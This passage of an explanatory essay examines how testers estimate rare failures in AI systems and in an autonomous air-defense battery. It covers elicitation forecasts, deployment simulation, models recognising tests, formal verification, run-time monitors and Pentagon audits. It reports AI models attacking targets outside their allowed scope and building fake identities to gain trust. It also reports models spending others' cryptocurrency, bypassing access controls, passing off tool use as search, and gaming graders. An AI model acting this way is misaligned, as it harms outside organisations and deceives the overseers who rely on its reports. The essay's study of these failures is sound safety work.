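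1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, even though no single request looks dangerous. More often, a few requests with unusually high probabilities account for most of the risk. A test of 1,000 requests will probably not include the worst of 100,000, so Jones and colleagues estimate that request's probability from the highest probabilities found in the test.

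Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. For many behaviors, they found approximately that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *C* and *β* are constants. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. A tenfold increase in requests has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found nothing.

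To find the two constants, the researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, convert each to the score −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three distributions, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale.

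They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which testers can calculate from the model without sampling answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, with 100 to 1,000 requests in the test and up to 90,000 in the forecast, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

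Another experiment was closer to a test of tendencies. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in an open-ended task than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

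Their longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the tests. They expect the method to work at larger scales but have not tested it there. The method also assumes that requests in the test and in real use come from the same distribution, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests until something works.

Weapons testers could use the same idea by running each scenario 100 times with different random noise in the simulated radar and recording how often the battery fires on a friendly helicopter. The failure rates in the ten worst scenarios would help them predict the worst rate in a much larger set. But the forecast depends on failures becoming gradually more likely from one scenario to the next. The battery's fault with a 65th object appears without that gradual increase to warn testers, and so does a failure caused by a hidden trigger, like the four-space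 indentation that made Oak fail at hacking puzzles.

### Cheaper measurements and different wordings

Angell and colleagues found a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities for whole answers, not only for one fixed sentence. They make an unsafe version of the model through activation steering, which adds a pattern associated with harmful answers to the model's internal activity. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it, as in importance sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, for which 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answer. In general, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

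Outside testers often cannot use this method because it requires access to the model's weights. The researchers tried it only on fairly small models that answered a single message without long reasoning. Like any importance sample, the estimate can miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely produces.

Another model, Grok-3, then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 5,000 tries, but the worst rewording of that question drew a harmful answer 45% of the time. Taking the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change in wording. Still, a tester who used only the original question would have badly underestimated the risk from people who ask the same thing differently.

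The researchers could reliably predict the worst results on 70% of the reworded requests using the other 30%. This is easier than predicting answers to new kinds of request, because the random split put rewordings of the same questions in both groups.

### Where the requests come from

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation, which works toward a rare failure in stages, to language models. They need only to send a model prompts, not to have access to its weights. Their program draws a random point in a 200-dimensional space and converts it into a string of 40 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), using a second, usually smaller, model's numerical representation of each token.

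The program searched for answers at least 20,000 tokens long and answers made up almost entirely of repetition. These behaviors waste computing time but are not otherwise dangerous, and testers can measure them exactly. The program found them in all ten open models it tested, using between 200 and 3,700 prompts in each case. It also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, gave an over-long answer to about one prompt in 3,000, and that GPT-5.4, at its highest effort, did so for about one in 76.

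The estimates depended heavily on how the program made its prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave over-long answers to 55% of prompts when the program built them from that model's own token representations, but to less than 1% when it used those of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The program generated prompts by drawing random points in a 200-dimensional space, which is not how users choose their words. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behavior happens in real use.

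OpenAI has the opposite advantage, because it can test a new model on a huge number of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. Testers take a recent conversation with an older model, remove that model's last answer and have the new model write one. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed. AI graders then count how often each known kind occurs. After the release, testers repeat the counts on real conversations with the new model and compare them with the forecast.

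OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. Across the releases studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

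For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They were better than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The second result is more important because a developer doesn't need a forecast if the new model behaves like the old one.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they used the simulator to regenerate GPT-5.4's answers in real conversations. The rates still differed from those in actual use, so most of the error came from the simulator, not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect simulator, their largest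 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behavior would appear 5,000 times in every billion messages, and people send language models billions of messages a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. The forecasts also reflect how people used the older model, so they may miss behavior that depends on a tool the older model did not have.

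### Behaviors nobody has defined

Extrapolation requires a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behavior. Jones and colleagues used a harmful sentence or a keyword, Angell and colleagues used a judge, and Eshra and colleagues measured length and repetition. Without such a rule, a request has no elicitation probability to extrapolate, so none of these methods can be applied to a type of behavior that nobody has defined.

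Testers could count any answer that a careful reviewer would object to, so that a forecast would include objectionable behaviors nobody had named. But the ten most dangerous requests in the test might all bring out the same familiar behavior, and the forecast would be based on that behavior even if a different one became the more serious risk in a larger set of requests.

The audit in deployment simulation does look for new types of misaligned behavior. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They call this limited evidence because calculator hacking is only one behavior, is fairly common, and had already been discovered when they ran the audit. They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type in more than about three in 100,000 messages. An audit of real conversations found none, which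 supports the prediction only for types that an automated audit can recognize.

OpenAI accepted in a January 2026 post on its alignment blog that some unknown failures will appear only when people use a model in the real world. Its researchers proposed checking users' reactions for signs that the model had not helped them, including signs the users had not noticed themselves. The army could also watch for unexpected behavior in the field, but it might learn of a failure only after the battery had shot down a friendly aircraft.

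### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it acts. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests, but it also mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

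A model that can recognize a test when asked may not be thinking about whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before acting. In two groups of tests for misaligned behavior, the model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about oversight appeared in 62% and 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

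Sampling assumes that tests show how a system ordinarily behaves, which may not hold if a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, but misbehaves on average once in 500 other tasks. In 10,000 tests, it will fail to recognize about 100, and it has an 82% chance of behaving well in all of them. If it does, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. But if it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its true failure rate on real tasks is 19 in 10,000, more than six times that limit. If it recognized every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

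The error can also go the other way, because a model might behave worse when it believes its actions have no real consequences. If a model recognizes a propensity test, testers may not know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

### What GPT-6 Astra did in simulated attacks

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on real incidents in which models had attacked outside targets during security exercises.

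The researchers gave the model a difficult hacking challenge and a list of the computers it was allowed to attack. They also gave it a summary of earlier work, in which every attempt had failed, and made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident. Other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers, the internet and the people the model contacted, so it could do no real harm. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a model and ran each one five times. They also switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, which would probably have stopped much of what followed.

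In 29% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project that was not on its list. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. In some runs GPT-6 Astra created fake identities or made harmless contributions first to win the trust of the project's maintainers. The rates could have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while a model was still trying to get past a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs.

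The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often provoked such attacks in early testing. In 82% of those runs, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. An automated reply always told it to continue using its best judgment, and in 44% of the runs the model treated this as approval. Adding one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", cut the number of full attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

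That sentence clearly helped, but the remaining attack rate is uncertain. Even if all 49 runs were independent, four attacks would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the runs were not fully independent because they came from only ten scenarios. The researchers also chose those scenarios because they had provoked attacks, so the attack rate in these runs does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack in ordinary security work.

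Souly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its environment were simulated, but give no overall rate. From reading the records, they believe it did so more than the two older models. It sometimes gave the simulation as a reason for attacking a target outside its list. This may explain part of the increase from one model to the next, but the researchers could not determine how much.

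Within a single run, GPT-6 Astra could describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had described as probably real. Its stated reasons may have been excuses. In one case it decided that a file's digital fingerprint was fake, saying it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint had 64. The software that searched the records for such reasoning also missed some of it, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning differed from that of earlier models.

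To settle the question, researchers would need to compare runs that were identical except for what the model believed about its targets. They cannot set that belief directly or safely make the targets real. Souly and colleagues still consider the results concerning, because GPT-6 Astra broke the rules of the exercise whether or not it thought the targets were simulated.

More realistic tests should reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer real conversations again in their simulator, a copy of the model labeled 5.1% of the results as tests, almost the same share as for actual use. They also simulated the work of programming agents, using another model to imitate the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original files and records of past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about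 the same as guessing. But this approach needs records of similar work, and a developer may have few records of the rare, dangerous situations that most need testing.

### Incidents that developers found months later

The incidents behind the British study happened on real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal evaluation. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

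By mid-October, OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family used someone else's cryptocurrency to make a payment during a test. OpenAI found out in September, when it was already releasing that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra.

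Both incidents took place in OpenAI's own testing and research, not with customers after a model had passed its tests. As with the battery that fired at falling wreckage, the behavior occurred during the tests, but nobody flagged it at the time. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct. In the essay that Forlini quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that such oversights make future cheating more likely, because training rewards any cheating that the grader misses.

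The 19 reports do not show how often such incidents occur, because OpenAI did not say how many runs it searched to find them. The list is also incomplete. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes attacks that outside researchers found and OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. By September 26 the company had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

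In both the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether its actions were ethical or permitted. Someone reading that reasoning at the time might have caught the actions. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning reveals about possible misbehavior.

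### Weapons that might recognize tests

A simple target classifier takes in a radar echo or an image and produces a label, such as "missile" or "helicopter". It does not reason about where the input came from, so it does not work out that it is being tested or plan to behave well until the test is over. It may respond differently to simulated and real echoes, but that is an ordinary simulator error.

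A weapon built on a general-purpose model might recognize when it is being tested. If the battery's software could read its orders, remember earlier engagements and reason about what to do, it could notice that its radio never failed or that the same 20 factors kept changing. Testers could then no longer treat 10,000 passes as 10,000 samples of its behavior in war. The experiments on language models don't show how often this would happen in a weapon. A developer could make it less likely by giving the model only the information it needs to fight.

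The opposite mistake could be at least as dangerous. Armies hold exercises with real equipment, and a battery that mistook a real airliner for part of an exercise might fire on it as if no one were aboard. GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave the simulated nature of its targets as a reason for attacking them, even when the errors it thought it had noticed did not exist.

The army could borrow from deployment simulation by replaying months of recorded radar data to each new version of the software and checking whether it would have fired on any of the aircraft that flew past. That would realistically test how the battery behaves in peacetime. But the army has very few recordings of real attacks, so it would have to invent most wartime scenarios, and a general-purpose model might recognize those as tests.

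## What other evidence adds and what a weapons review can conclude

Engineers can sometimes prove that the battery's software has a certain property for every input in a stated set, and they can add a separate device that blocks a class of actions regardless of the software's output. Either can support a claim that a behavior will never occur, but only if someone defines that behavior exactly and the assumptions behind the proof or the device hold.

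### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property. For a neural network, engineers usually run a verifier, a program that takes a range for each input and calculates the range each later value could reach.

Suppose a tiny network gives each object a threat score based on its speed *x* and its closeness *y*, both scaled from 0 to 1. It has two internal nodes:

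*a* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

*b* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

The score is 0.5*a* + 0.3*b*, and the battery fires at 0.8. Each node can reach 1, so a first estimate of the highest possible score is 0.8, which does not rule out a shot. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *y* is at least 0.5, *b* cannot exceed 0.5 and the score cannot exceed 0.65. If *y* is at most 0.5, *a* cannot exceed 0.5 and the score cannot exceed 0.55. These two calculations prove that the battery never fires for any of the infinitely many combinations of speed and closeness.

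This method is called branch and bound. Each node can be either at zero or above it, so a network with 300 such nodes could in principle require 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Verifiers avoid nearly all of them because the calculated ranges often show that a node stays at zero, or stays above it, throughout a region of inputs.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its output is an instruction to do nothing or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. The original design looked up the instruction in a table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers feared was too large for certified aircraft computers. They experimentally replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes and five inputs: the distance,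 direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft.

Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) called insufficient to prove that the networks had no faulty behavior. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and used a verifier to search for an input that violated each one. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input in the stated range. The table shows some of their results.

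| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises doing nothing (two versions) | 42 for each version | proved for all |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for doing nothing stays below a set threshold | 45 | proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Under similar conditions, doing nothing is never the worst-rated choice | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
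| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a sharp turn | 1 | out of time |
| With a large vertical separation, after advising a gentle left turn, the network repeats that advice or advises doing nothing | 1 | violated |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, and the people who wrote the property had not allowed for that. The remaining violation was a real fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

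Even if all ten properties held, the aircraft could still collide. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a series of advice and how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore worked backward from collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.3 million groups and calculated, second by second, which earlier positions and advice could have led to each. To keep the calculation finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks received. Whenever they found a path to a collision, they replayed it on the original networks.

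They had hoped to prove the system safe, but they usually found a collision within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

Random testing could easily have missed such failures. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 17 collisions. When they began at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs. A tester who ran 1.5 million encounters of that kind would have had a 93% chance of seeing no collision. The tester could then have used the rule of three to report a collision rate below one in 500,000, which would have been correct for random encounters. In 150 million such runs,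 every collision involved a protected aircraft flying slower than 344 feet per second, but Bak and Tran found a collision at 964 feet per second.

They did prove the rounded version safe when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. To have that guarantee, an operator would have to fly the rounded version within that speed range. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. After advising a rapid climb, its network could unsafely reverse and advise a rapid descent.

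### The scale of current proofs

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of about two minutes per question, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools all used branch and bound. A small team built one of the three, which finished second overall, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

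The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The largest open language models have thousands of times as many. The winning tool answered all 18 questions about the classifier, but these concerned only whether small changes to the pixels of a particular picture could change its label. A proof that they cannot covers that picture and its near copies, but does not show how the network would label another picture of the same object.

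Some much smaller networks were harder to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties in the time allowed. Another tool reported proving all 200. Nobody refuted that result, but the test was poorly suited to catching false proofs because its designers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples.

Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the competition's winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype. A reviewer should therefore prefer proofs that a separate program can check. Requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition's organizers.

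### Rules that sensor data cannot express

Engineers can state "never fire outside this area" exactly: for every input, if the calculated point of interception lies outside a given boundary, the output must not be a command to fire. They can't state "never attack a civilian" this way, because whether someone is a civilian depends on their role and conduct, and two people who look identical to a camera can have different legal status.

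Even "never fire on an airliner" is difficult to prove, because nobody has a formula that picks out every radar echo an airliner could produce. Engineers could instead prove that the battery never fires on anything that sends a valid civil transponder code. That proof would be useful but would not protect an airliner whose transponder had failed.

One of the competition's tests used a neural network, instead of a definition, to specify which pictures to check. The network drew a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the rest of the scene, and a second network estimated the distance from the picture. Verifiers could then check the second network on every picture the first could draw for a small range of those five numbers. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, proving 8 properties and refuting 12. But the proofs don't cover pictures that the first network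 cannot draw, and a simulator that never produces certain situations has the same weakness.

### Run-time monitors and hard limits

A run-time monitor is a simpler component that watches a system in use and blocks or overrides forbidden actions. In the common Simplex design, a capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers can verify serves as the backup. The monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design for learned software because engineers can limit what the software may do without verifying all of it.

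In the battery, the monitor would sit between the decision software and the launchers. It could enforce four limits:

| Limit | Rule | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The interception point must lie inside the defended zone and outside the civil air corridor | interceptions in the corridor |
| Time | The launchers stay armed for 30 minutes after the crew's order | shots after the crew's order has expired |
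| Target type | The target must be flying faster than 150 meters per second | shots at helicopters |
| Ammunition | The battery may launch at most two interceptors at each track and eight in each armed period | emptying the launchers at falling wreckage |

The monitor checks every launch command at the last step, so it does not matter which of the 95 trillion combinations produced the command or what the software had in memory. Engineers have to verify a few comparisons and two kinds of counter, which is much easier than verifying a neural network. The limit of eight interceptors would help with the wreckage, but the limit of two for each track might not, because every falling piece could look like a new track.

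These guarantees hold only if the monitor works, receives accurate information and controls the only path to the launchers. Suppose the decision software requests a wrongful shot in one engagement out of 100,000, and the monitor misses 1% of those requests. If these errors are independent, a wrongful shot will occur in one engagement out of ten million on average. But if both components rely on the same faulty radar position, the monitor may miss every such request, raising the rate to one in 100,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly notes that duplicate computers can share design faults, and it favors different algorithms or sensors. The battery's monitor could have its own navigation receiver and transponder reader.

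Even within its limits, the battery could shoot down a friendly jet crossing the defended zone at 200 meters per second. It could also fail to fire at a real missile or shut down its radar in a storm, since a monitor that only blocks shots cannot make the battery fire or keep its radar on. If 1,000 batteries shared a fault, they could launch 8,000 interceptors before all of them reached their limits.

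The limits also create new ways to fail. The battery would not fire at an attack drone flying below the speed limit, and after eight launches it could not fire at another missile until the crew armed it again. An enemy who learned the rules might attack along the civil corridor. In many machines the backup can bring the machine to a safe stop, but holding fire may be the most dangerous choice for people under missile attack. The army could reduce this problem with a simple backup program that engages only objects falling toward the airfield on a ballistic path.

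### Assurance cases and staged fielding

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Department of Defense lists assurance cases among its recommended practices, along with run-time monitoring and the certification of systems for particular tasks. For the battery, the main claim might be that version 4.2 is acceptably safe for defending one named airfield, with a crew supervising it, for the next 12 months. Several smaller claims would support it:

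| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The battery never intercepts anything outside its zone | proof of the monitor's code; live tests of the launch lock | wrong position data |
| It rarely fires on friendly aircraft inside the zone | three million clean simulated runs; directed search; 40 live flights | situations the simulator leaves out |
| The crew can stop a mistaken engagement | timed exercises with false alarms the crew does not expect | less time to decide in combat |
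| The army will notice new kinds of behavior | complete logs; people assigned to review them | nobody has time to read them |

Writing the argument down exposes missing evidence. A reviewer of the Patriot in 2002 would have found no evidence listed beside the claim about the crew, because the Army had never tested that claim.

Fielding the weapon in stages adds evidence from real conditions while limiting the harm a mistake could do. At first, the launchers could stay disconnected while the software tracked ordinary air traffic. If it tracked 2,000 aircraft a day for 300 days and issued no command to fire, the rule of three would support an upper limit of one wrongful shot per 200,000 aircraft. The evidence would actually support only a weaker limit, because many of those sightings would be the same airliners on the same routes. Next, the army could connect the launchers but require the crew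 to approve every shot. Later, at a base with no civil air traffic, it could let the weapon fire automatically. All of this evidence would come from peacetime unless an enemy attacked.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could justify extremely low failure rates by combining evidence in this way. Each kind of evidence is usually too weak on its own, there is no agreed method for combining different kinds, and experts who combine them by judgment can easily become overconfident. A proof may also contain a mistake or start from the wrong specification.

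Suppose a reviewer has two separate arguments that the battery is safe and thinks each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both are wrong. But if three of those five percentage points come from an assumption both arguments share about how rain affects radar, the chance that both are wrong is at least 3%. The reviewer would need to trace both arguments back to their assumptions to notice the shared one.

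That objection applies most strongly to claims such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The combined evidence has much less to support if an army claims only that wrongful shots are rarer than one in 100,000 engagements and that no armed period can involve more than eight interceptors.

### What auditors found at the Pentagon

Recent audits suggest that the Pentagon is short of people to check these arguments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, and the projects included systems that recognize targets automatically.

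Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service. The office that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten posts and did not expect to fill the rest.

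EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the department's responsible-AI council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The survey took place in mid-2025, when some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. An answer of "don't know" may mean only that one official had not been told, but any assurance case that relies on monitoring after fielding needs a definite answer.

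GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the department's testing policies for weapons in general with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the beginning, test repeatedly as a design develops, collect user feedback throughout, and use digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product). Policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department and the military services agreed with seven and partly agreed with five, and the Navy rejected one on user feedback. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and some policy changes were not due until January 2028.

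GAO's main aim in that report was faster delivery, but involving testers early would also help with unanticipated behavior. A separate monitor and complete logs are much easier to design into a battery than to add to a finished one. Better digital twins would leave out fewer real situations, but as simulators they would still leave out some.

In May 2025, the secretary of defense ordered the department's independent test office to reduce its staff, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts. Some of the remaining staff now cover programs outside their expertise. Staff also told GAO that the military services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

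### How much proof to demand

Armies already use weapons and soldiers that nobody can prove safe. Artillery shells miss, and human crews shoot down friendly aircraft. On one view, a weapons review should therefore assess whether an autonomous weapon's risk is acceptable and bounded, as for any other weapon. American policy broadly takes this approach. It does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, and it calls for officials to minimize failures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

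Refusing a weapon can also cause harm. If an airfield has no air-defense battery, incoming missiles will hit it. A reviewer who demanded proof that no unanticipated behavior remained would have to reject every air-defense system, including those with human crews.

The comparison with soldiers is imperfect, though, because soldiers make different mistakes from one another, while 1,000 copies of a program can all make the same mistake in the same minute. A court can also ask a soldier why he fired, and can punish him. If a reviewer can call a risk acceptable without giving a figure or saying who will bear it, the test cannot rule out any weapon.

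Accepting a bounded risk also requires a bound that will hold in war. A failure rate estimated in simulation may not hold once the enemy changes tactics, but enforced limits on area and ammunition will, as long as the monitor and its sensors work. The argument for accepting bounded risk is therefore much stronger when the bound comes from enforced limits.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The law of war requires commanders to aim at military targets and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Commanders cannot do either if they do not know what a weapon will attack. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable their effects are.

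The scope of the ICRC's proposed ban depends on what "sufficiently" means. If it is enough to know where, when and against what kinds of object a weapon may use force, a battery with tight limits could count as sufficiently predictable even though nobody can predict its every decision. Similarly, a gunner cannot say exactly where the next shell will land but knows how widely shells scatter, and can judge whether a village is too close. Requiring every decision to be predictable would extend the ban to almost any weapon that relies on complex learned software. The ICRC seems to intend the looser meaning, because it recommends limits on targets, area, duration and scale for the autonomous weapons it would still allow.

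The two views can therefore agree on clear cases. If the battery defends a base in closed airspace with all four limits in force, its effects are reasonably predictable and its risk is bounded, so its use could be acceptable under both views. Suppose instead that an army sends 50 armed drones over a city for six hours to find enemy trucks. The permitted area contains thousands of civilians, and no simple measurement separates an army truck from a delivery truck, so the limit on target type depends on the same learned software it is supposed to restrain. Using the drones should be unacceptable under both views unless the army has much better evidence.

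When there is little evidence and the need is urgent, someone who accepts bounded risk may let a commander take the risk, while the ICRC's rule would forbid it. The ICRC has the better argument here because nearly every wartime request is urgent, so an exception for urgency could apply to most of them. A reasonable compromise is to require enforced limits on any weapon of this kind before it enters service, and to debate only how strict those limits should be.

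The reviewer could approve a particular version of the battery's software for a particular site and period, and list the limits, the estimated failure rate, the mix of situations that estimate is based on, and the kinds of failure that remain possible. The approval should lapse if the software or the surroundings change in a way the evidence does not cover. The reviewer could also state that the battery cannot launch more than eight interceptors in an armed period unless the monitor fails, but no evidence described here would justify stating that the battery has no unanticipated behaviors.

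### Who answers for an act nobody foresaw

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that states agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. The agreement is harder to apply when a weapon does something nobody listed as a possibility. The Department of Defense says autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user toward the designer, developer and tester, but all of them might truthfully say that they did not foresee what happened.

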